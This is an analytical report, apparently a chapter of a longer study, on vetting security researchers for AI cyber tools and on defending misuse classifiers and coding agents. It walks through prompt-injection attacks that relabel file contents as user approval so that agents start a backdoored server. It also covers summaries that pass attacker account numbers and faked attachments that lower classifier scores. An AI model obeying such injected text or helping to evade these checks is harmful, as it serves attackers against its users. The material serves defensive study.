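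An applicant on OpenAI's community forum reports in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success* that Persona, the outside company that handles the identity check, accepted their documents, but OpenAI still said that it could not verify them or that the account was ineligible. Support staff said they had no way to find out why. Anthropic had approved the same person instantly.

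OpenAI has since acknowledged a different error, a technical problem in its verification process. It fixed the problem, removed access from the individuals affected and apologised. They had to apply again under the current rules, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI says its support staff cannot overturn a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. It also does not offer the programme in every region.

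An approved researcher can still lose the whole account. *ChatGPT deactivates accounts without warning, even Pro* (2026) describes one subscriber who lost access on November 7 and was reportedly enrolled in an OpenAI programme for cybersecurity specialists. Several other users said that OpenAI had rejected their appeals within minutes. The company had not explained the deactivations when the article appeared the next day, so it is unclear whether they were mistakes.

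Other applicants had a much better experience. An independent researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) reports that Claude blocked their security work in the morning and Anthropic approved their application in the afternoon. Anthropic now aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team reviews.

The rules for Red Team Access favour established firms. An independent tester cannot apply as an individual, and a new company may lack both a year-old registration and two certified testers. One recent CVE credit in the firm's name can make up for this, but many testers' findings belong to their clients and never become public.

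Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) raises the broader concern that a security firm's success may depend partly on the approval of AI companies, which now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools.

Anthropic replies that it wants to give defenders access as widely as it responsibly can. It says it may refuse applicants because of the nature of their work, because it has trouble confirming who they are, or because a government might compel an organisation to share its access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, and those who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait.

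Both companies also offer help that does not require access to the highest tiers. Anthropic's enterprise customers can have Mythos scan their code without direct access to the model, and the company has set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* offers subsidised access to nonprofits, open-source maintainers and critical infrastructure organisations. These offers do little for an independent penetration tester whose main problem is getting approval.

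### Recording where an agent's context came from

A similar problem arises with AI agents, which are models that can run commands, edit files or send messages. An agent may read in a file that the user has approved a dangerous action. The file's author, not the user, supplied that context, and the agent needs to detect this.

The software around an agent, called a harness, labels each piece of text as coming from the developer, the user or a tool. Models learn to give less authority to tool results, which include the contents of files. This protection fails if the harness changes the labels.

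In *When Context Gets Root*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, a project containing a server with an obvious backdoor and a file with an instruction to start the server. The agent read the instruction, inspected the server and refused. When the instruction was instead to delegate the task to a second agent, the harness presented the task to that agent as a message from the user. The second agent, which used the same model, started the server.

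Codex can also have a separate model review risky actions. In this case, the reviewer recognised the danger but allowed the action because "the user explicitly approved this exact action", even though the approval had come from the attacker's file.

He and colleagues tested 13 harmful goals on six coding agents. The attacks achieved every goal on all six agents when nothing reviewed the agents' actions. Three of the agents offered automatic review, and the attacks achieved every goal on those even with it turned on. An average of 97% of attempts succeeded once the harness had relabelled a file's contents as a user message, and 80% succeeded when the contents were relabelled as part of a second agent's standing instructions. Scheduled tasks and saved goals caused the same confusion.

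Summaries can also erase the record of where text came from. When a conversation becomes too long, a harness may have a model summarize the earlier part. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic summaries in Codex and Claude Code. Every one entered the conversation as a user message, even though it could contain text from documents and attackers.

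This undermines defences such as Progent, which reads the user's request and draws up a list of permitted actions. In one test, a user named the account that should receive the rent, but an attacker's document gave a different one. When Progent worked from a leading model's summary, it permitted payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases. With another model drawing up the list, the figure was 59%. Progent never permitted the payment when it worked from the user's own words.

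The summaries usually marked attackers' commands as suspicious but rarely marked false information presented as ordinary data. Pandey and Bhujang's log-reading model had a similar weakness: it ignored blunt commands but often accepted forged claims of authority.

Fei and colleagues prove that better summaries cannot fully solve this. Suppose a system decides whether to accept a record, such as an account number in a document, from the text alone. Then

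P(accepts a genuine record) − P(accepts a forged record) ≤ D

where D measures how different genuine and forged records look on average. It is 0 if they are indistinguishable and 1 if they never look alike. The proof rests on the fact that the decision depends only on the text, so the system can treat the two kinds of record differently only as far as their texts differ. If D is 0.1, a system that accepts 95% of genuine records must accept at least 85% of forged ones.

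The same limit applies to a misuse classifier that judges attached files only by their contents. If an attacker attaches exactly what an honest developer would, D is zero and the classifier must accept the attacker's files as often as the developer's.

Fei and colleagues give the agent and the permission system different inputs. The agent still reads the summary, but the permission system receives only the user's original messages. The harness adds a cryptographic tag to each message when it arrives, then checks that the messages are unaltered, complete and in order. If any check fails, the system permits no actions. An attacker can therefore stop the agent from working but cannot expand its permissions.

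No attack succeeded against this defence in 40 test episodes, and it withstood eight attacks that the researchers designed to beat it. A simpler defence, telling the summarising model to leave out account numbers, still allowed the attacker's transfer in 41% of banking episodes. A list that names no recipient may allow payment to anyone.

The tags protect an honest user from other people's text, but they don't help when the user is the attacker. They also label anything users paste into their messages as the users' own words. If a user asks the agent to pay whatever account is listed on an invoice, the system needs a way to authenticate the invoice's source.

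Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, extend the idea to chains of agents. Each instruction carries a digital signature and a record of the instruction it came from. Its permissions are the ones that the earlier instruction, the tool and the organisation all allow:

new permissions = earlier permissions ∩ tool permissions ∩ organisation permissions

An instruction can therefore lose permissions as it passes between agents but never gain them. If the user's original request did not allow access to passwords, no file an agent reads later can grant it.

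Rajagopalan and Rao report that their system detected every attack in their tests with no false alarms. They chose the attacks themselves, so attackers who adapt to the system may evade it. The signature proves only which agent issued an instruction. An attacker could still use a hostile file to get that agent to misuse the permissions it already has, for example by deleting the wrong documents in a folder it may edit.

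## A program submitted with its source code, build files and documentation

Verifying who holds an account doesn't establish who owns the program that person uploads. The source code, build files and documentation in the running example seem to provide evidence of ownership, because a developer is more likely than an intruder to have them. Their weight depends on who else could have them, how hard they are to fake convincingly, and what a company can learn by checking them. The table adds a fourth attachment, a signed record of how the program was built.

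| Attachment | Who else could have it | Cost of faking it | Possible check | What a passed check proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Anyone, if it is public | Minutes, with an AI model | Compare it with what the program does | The description is accurate |
| Source code | Anyone, if it is public; a malware author; a thief | Minutes for an unrelated project, far more for source that matches the program | Rebuild the program and compare | This source produces this program |
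| Build files | Anyone who has the source | Minutes, with an AI model | Run them in isolation | The files work and nothing is missing |
| Signed build record | Anyone who downloads a public release | An attack on the build service | Verify the signature | Which service built the program, and from what |

Nothing in the last column concerns what the user plans to do with the answer.

### Documentation that attackers generate or copy

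Kaspersky's *Malicious code on GitHub* describes GitVenom, a campaign whose unknown operators created over 200 fake projects on GitHub and used AI to write detailed guides in several languages. *GitVenom campaign targets gamers and crypto investors* (Paganini, 2025) adds that the guides included instructions for compiling the code. The operators also made the projects look active by updating a timestamp file every few minutes, which added tens of thousands of changes to the projects' histories. Trend Micro found that AI-generated guides had replaced fake download pages as the main lure in another campaign.

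Copying real documentation takes even less work. Vulners' *MAL-2026-4680 Malicious code in tailwind-style-typography (npm)* records a package on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, that reproduced an official plugin's guide and source code word for word. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) found 14 malicious npm packages that one attacker had published within four hours. Several listed the genuine project's web page as their own, and version numbers such as 1.0.7265 suggested a long history of releases.

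Other people's apparent approval is no harder to fake. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) describes a project that presented itself as a blockchain application and stole cryptocurrency. At least 109 of its 111 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, were probably fake.

Documentation gives some evidence of whether a package is malicious, as long as attackers neglect it. *A Large-scale Fine-grained Analysis of Packages in Open-Source Software Ecosystems* (2024) found that malicious packages tended to have shorter descriptions and fewer listed authors, and to lack web addresses. But the paper advises against relying heavily on these signs, because attackers can correct them once they learn that detectors use them.

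A company could check whether the documentation matches the program. This would have exposed GitVenom, whose code did less than half of what its guides described, but not an attacker who accurately documents a real program and hides harmful code next to it. OpenSourceMalware's *Cybersecurity Startup Publishes Infostealers to NPM* (2026) examines five packages that posed as helpers for popular AI tools. Each had a well-written guide and a folder of genuine, working code, but a separate script ran during installation and sent the developer's email addresses, cloud account names and other details to the publisher. Anyone who inspected only the main folder would have found nothing wrong. The publisher had also prepared a script to release one package under 20 version numbers, to make it seem to have existed for a long time.

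*ConfuGuard* (2025), a detector for packages with misleading names, found an even closer imitation. The Java package looked identical to the real one at first glance, but someone had added a network call that stole users' credentials.

These attackers wanted to fool programmers, not an AI company's classifier. The cases show that convincing documentation takes little effort to produce, but not how often it would mislead a misuse classifier.

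### Source code and the rebuild check

A classifier can infer something about a user who has the source code of a closed-source product, but almost nothing if the product is open-source. Malware authors also have the source and build files for their own malware, and some of that code is public. GitVenom's victims ended up with AsyncRAT and Quasar, two open-source programs for taking over a computer. Anyone could send an AI model a compiled copy of either one with its complete and authentic source code.

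The obvious check is whether the source produces the program. According to Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source, instructions and build environment can recreate the program exactly, bit for bit. A company could therefore

1. run the user's build files on the user's source code, in an isolated environment with the same versions of the tools,
2. compute a hash of the result, a short fingerprint that in practice differs if even one bit differs, and
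3. compare it with the hash of the program the user submitted.

Compiling the submitted source and checking that the result matches the submitted program would stop an attacker who attached the files of an unrelated open-source project, but many honest developers would also fail the check. Compilers often write the time, the folder name or other details of the developer's computer into the finished program, so the same source can produce a slightly different program on another machine. A failed match should therefore not lower the program's misuse score, but it should not raise it either. A looser comparison would pass more honest programs, but would also make it easier for an attacker to hide differences.

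The check has a loophole if the company accepts whatever build files the user supplies. An attacker could put the compiled program among the project's files, perhaps disguised as test data, and write a build script that copies it into place. The rebuilt program would then match the submitted one, even though it wasn't compiled from the source code. To prevent this, the company has to make sure that the program comes from the readable code.

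A genuine match shows that the source belongs to the program, but not that the user has a legitimate connection to either. If the source is public, the user may have downloaded both. If it isn't, the user is probably a developer, a contractor or somebody who stole it.

A match does reduce one kind of harm, whoever the user is. Somebody with the source can already read how the program works, so explaining its logic reveals little. That could justify helping a developer understand a crash, but not helping with malware or listing security flaws, which are just as useful to an attacker who has the source.

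### Signed build records

A build record names the source code a program was built from and the service that built it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification, grades these records by how hard they are to forge. Level 1 records are trivial to forge. At level 2, a hosted service builds the program and signs the record, so forging it takes a deliberate attack, though possibly an easy one. Level 3 also requires the service to keep its signing secrets away from the build steps that users control, so forging a record takes an exploit beyond most attackers' abilities.

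Such records can expose a mismatch between a program and its supposed source. SLSA gives the example of The Great Suspender, whose publisher released software that was not built from the stated source code. A record from a trustworthy build service would have shown the real source.

The signature is only as reliable as the service that makes it. On May 11, 2026, attackers compromised 84 releases of 42 npm packages from the TanStack project, and the malware then spread to more than 170 packages. According to SLSA (2026), the attackers took a genuine access token from the build machine's memory and used it to sign their own releases. The resulting records were cryptographically valid and indistinguishable from real ones, so a classifier that checked only the signature would have accepted them. Several reports described the records as level 3, but the service did not meet that level's isolation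 requirements.

Even a sound record doesn't show that the user is connected with the project. A public release often comes with its record, so an attacker who downloads the program can attach both. To check the connection, a company could choose a code and ask the user to publish it in the project's repository, where the official source is kept. Anthropic uses a similar check when it has some applicants run a command to show that they administer a cloud account.

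Control of a project is still not evidence of good intentions. SLSA does not cover producers who deliberately make malicious software. An earlier version advised that users need some other basis for trusting the producer in those cases.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

In 2024, an attack on XZ Utils passed through almost every kind of trusted material described above. XZ Utils is a set of open-source compression tools that most Linux systems include. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) traces the attack back to 2021, when somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending the project useful improvements. Lasse Collin maintained the project as an unpaid hobby. Another user suddenly appeared and complained about slow releases, and by the end of 2022 Jia Tan could approve changes alone.

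Jia Tan also became the project's contact at OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that automatically tests open-source software for errors. In 2023 Jia Tan asked the service to stop testing with a feature that the backdoor would later use. An automated check confirmed that the request came from a listed contact with a history of contributions, and labelled it "ready to merge". OSS-Fuzz quickly approved the request, although neither the contact listing nor the past contributions showed that it was harmless.

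In February 2024, Jia Tan added the backdoor to the project inside two files that looked like test data. Unreadable or deliberately damaged files are unsurprising in a compression project. An altered build script extracted the hidden code and linked it into the finished library. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) points out that a direct change to the program's main code would have been obvious. The altered script was only in the release archives that Linux distributors download, not in the public repository. Once installed, the backdoor let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on affected servers without logging in.

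Andres Freund, a programmer, discovered the backdoor in xz/liblzma because remote logins were taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), published on March 29, reported that the bad versions had not yet spread widely and were mostly in pre-release systems. Freund was alerted by the program's behavior, after the source code, the maintainer's record and the documentation had raised no alarm.

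The checks above would have given little protection:

- A rebuild from the release archive would have reproduced the backdoor. As Lins and colleagues put it, a reproducible process does not help if the source archive is compromised.
- A rebuild in different conditions might have produced a clean library, because the script added the backdoor only when it detected a Debian or RPM package build on 64-bit Linux. Investigators could easily have mistaken the difference for an ordinary failure to reproduce.
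- The signature on the release proved that it came from a maintainer, which was correct.
- Comparing the archive with the public repository would have revealed the altered script. But honest developers also add files to their release archives, so a difference was weak evidence. In a sample of about 61 important Debian packages, only 10 used the archive that the hosting site generates directly from the repository.

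*Build Code is Still Code* proposes isolating the phases of a build from each other, and shows that this would have kept the backdoor out of the library. A company that rebuilds users' programs could do the same, which should also make it harder to pass off a copied program as the result of a build.

Ignoring the context altogether might also have worked. In *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025), language models summarised how the compiled library had changed since an earlier version, then judged the summaries without seeing any release notes. GPT-5 correctly marked the change as malicious. GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, judged the change benign from its own summaries but recognised the danger when given GPT-5's. This is a single case, the models had a clean version for comparison, and GPT-5 may have read about the backdoor in training.

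The Linux distributors who packaged XZ Utils were honest, and their files really did belong to the project. A classifier would have been right to trust the distributors but wrong to trust the program. A classifier should assess context about the sender separately from context about the file, and a reason to be less suspicious of one should not automatically make it less suspicious of the other.

### When the attachments contain part of the payload

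Ignoring attachments is the simplest way to stop them from misleading a classifier, but the classifier could then miss part of the payload, which XZ Utils shows can be in a build script or a test file. The same problem affects skills, which are packages of written instructions and scripts that people download to extend AI agents. The instructions describe the skill much as documentation describes a program, but the agent also acts on them.

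Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, assembled 3,944 malicious agent skills, most of which they generated and then ran in a sandbox to confirm the harm. The strongest detector made for skills caught 98.4% of those with harmful code but did far worse when the harm lay in the written instructions. In some attacks, neither the code nor the instructions looked fully malicious. For example, the instructions told the agent to download a file, and a script then ran it. Scanners for ordinary software packages checked only the code and prompt-injection detectors checked only the instructions, and combining their verdicts did not reveal how the two worked together. Some of these tools caught many attacks only by flagging nearly everything, including, in the worst case, 3,979 of 4,000 harmless skills.

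Real agent skills can hide harm in very little text. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes 82 skills that combined a harmless cover story with a hidden payload. One used a single line of configuration to send users' queries through the attacker's server.

### Ways to use the attachments

The table lists several ways a classifier could treat the attachments, the closest evidence for each, and whether anyone has published a test of that approach on AI misuse.

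| Design | Effect of the attachments | Closest evidence | Published test on AI misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the payload alone | None | Spam filters that ignored good words | None with attached files |
| Let context only raise the score | Can add suspicion | Monotone malware detectors | None |
| Cap the discount | Can lower the score by a fixed amount | The split-term spam filter | None |
| Send doubtful cases to review | A person weighs them | Analysts who check flagged software packages | None with attached files |
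| Judge the answer | None, if the judge does not see them | Claude Fable 5's classifiers | Only combined with judging requests |

The first three designs are closely related. Suppose f is an ordinary classifier, and the company runs it once on the payload alone and once on everything the user sent. It could then calculate

final score = the larger of f(everything) and f(payload) − c

where c is again the cap on the discount. With c at zero, context can only raise the score. With no limit on c, the classifier simply uses f(everything), and enough reassuring material can clear any payload. Scoring the payload alone drops the first term, so it would miss harm hidden in the build files.

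As long as the company can separate the payload from the rest of the submission, the cap holds for any classifier, even a language model that treats every false assurance in the documentation as true. The skills and XZ Utils show that this separation is the hard part. A request in ordinary language is even harder to divide, because the user's description of the task is part of both the payload and the context.

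If c is zero, no attachment can help an honest user whose payload is over the threshold. This is the incompatibility already described for monotone detectors. A small positive cap helps some of those users but loses some protection.

### Working through a capped discount

Suppose the classifier flags anything that scores 2.0 or more on a logarithmic scale like that of the spam filters. The numbers are again made up. The classifier has learned to subtract 1.8 when a user attaches source code, build files and documentation, which would be right if such files were about six times as common among honest users as among attackers. The company could let it subtract the full 1.8 or cap the subtraction at 0.5. In the table, everyone attaches the files.

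| User | Payload alone | Full discount of 1.8 | Discount capped at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, borderline payload | 2.3, flagged | 0.5, passed | 1.8, passed |
| Attacker, borderline payload | 2.3, flagged | 0.5, passed | 1.8, passed |
| Honest, more suspicious payload | 3.0, flagged | 1.2, passed | 2.5, flagged |
| Attacker, more suspicious payload | 3.0, flagged | 1.2, passed | 2.5, flagged |

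The cap blocks the attacker whose payload scores 3.0 and still lets the borderline honest request through. But it also lets the borderline attacker through, and it blocks an honest developer whose payload also scores 3.0. Faked files can get any payload through if it scores at least 2.0 but less than 2.5. Under the full discount, that range extends to 3.8.

If every attacker attached the files, the cap would protect the company no better than a threshold of 2.5. It would be the worse choice, because a threshold of 2.5 would also let through honest users with nothing to attach. A capped discount is therefore useful only while a fair number of attackers don't attach the files.

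A company could also combine the cap with a safety margin. Suppose it would have set its threshold at 2.5 but lowered it to 2.0 as a precaution. With a cap of 0.5, faked files can't get a request past the original threshold, so they can only let through requests that the company already considers probably harmless. Honest users who submit files can make some of the requests that the margin would otherwise have blocked.

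The cap has to apply to all the attachments together. If source code, build files and documentation could each lower the score by 0.5, a payload scoring 3.4 would pass. The cap also doesn't stop an attacker from making the payload itself look milder. Rewording a request or splitting it into parts might bring a score of 3.0 down to 2.4, and the attached files would then lower it enough to pass.

The cap could be higher for stronger evidence. Documentation might count for nothing, source code that passes a carefully isolated rebuild might get a cap of 0.5, and proof that the user controls the project might get a higher one. The right values would depend on how often attackers pass each check, which nobody has measured for requests to AI models.

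### Human review and judging the answer

The requests most worth reviewing are the ones the classifier would flag without the attachments but pass with them. In the original arithmetic, 605 requests in every million fall into this group, or 799 if every attacker attaches the files. A reviewer could notice that the documentation describes a different program, or ask the user to prove control of the project.

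Analysts do similar work for software packages. During three months of use, *ConfuGuard* flagged 1,561 packages, about 17 a day. Analysts judged 1,260 of them false alarms, and 63 were malware. An AI company that handled a million requests a day would have far more to review. The user would also have to wait for an answer, and somebody at the company might have to read a customer's unreleased source code. The npm packages with harmless code in the main folder show that reviewers can be fooled too, so they would need the results of a rebuild or a sandbox test as well as the files.

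The last design judges the answer the AI model would give. In the running example, it could allow an explanation of why the program crashes and block working code that exploits the crash. An attacker who attached somebody else's documentation would not benefit directly, because the judge would see only the answer. However, the model writing the answer would have read the attachments and might repeat a false claim, such as that the user maintains the program. The judge would have to disregard such claims.

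Judging answers takes more compute, because the model has to generate them before the classifier can decide. Fable 5's classifiers already examine the model's output, but Anthropic's published test results cover the whole system, so they don't show how much examining the output contributes.

It also works less well when a useful answer would itself be dangerous. Explaining the crash may require identifying the faulty line, which could also help an attacker, as could the repairs in the Amazon case.
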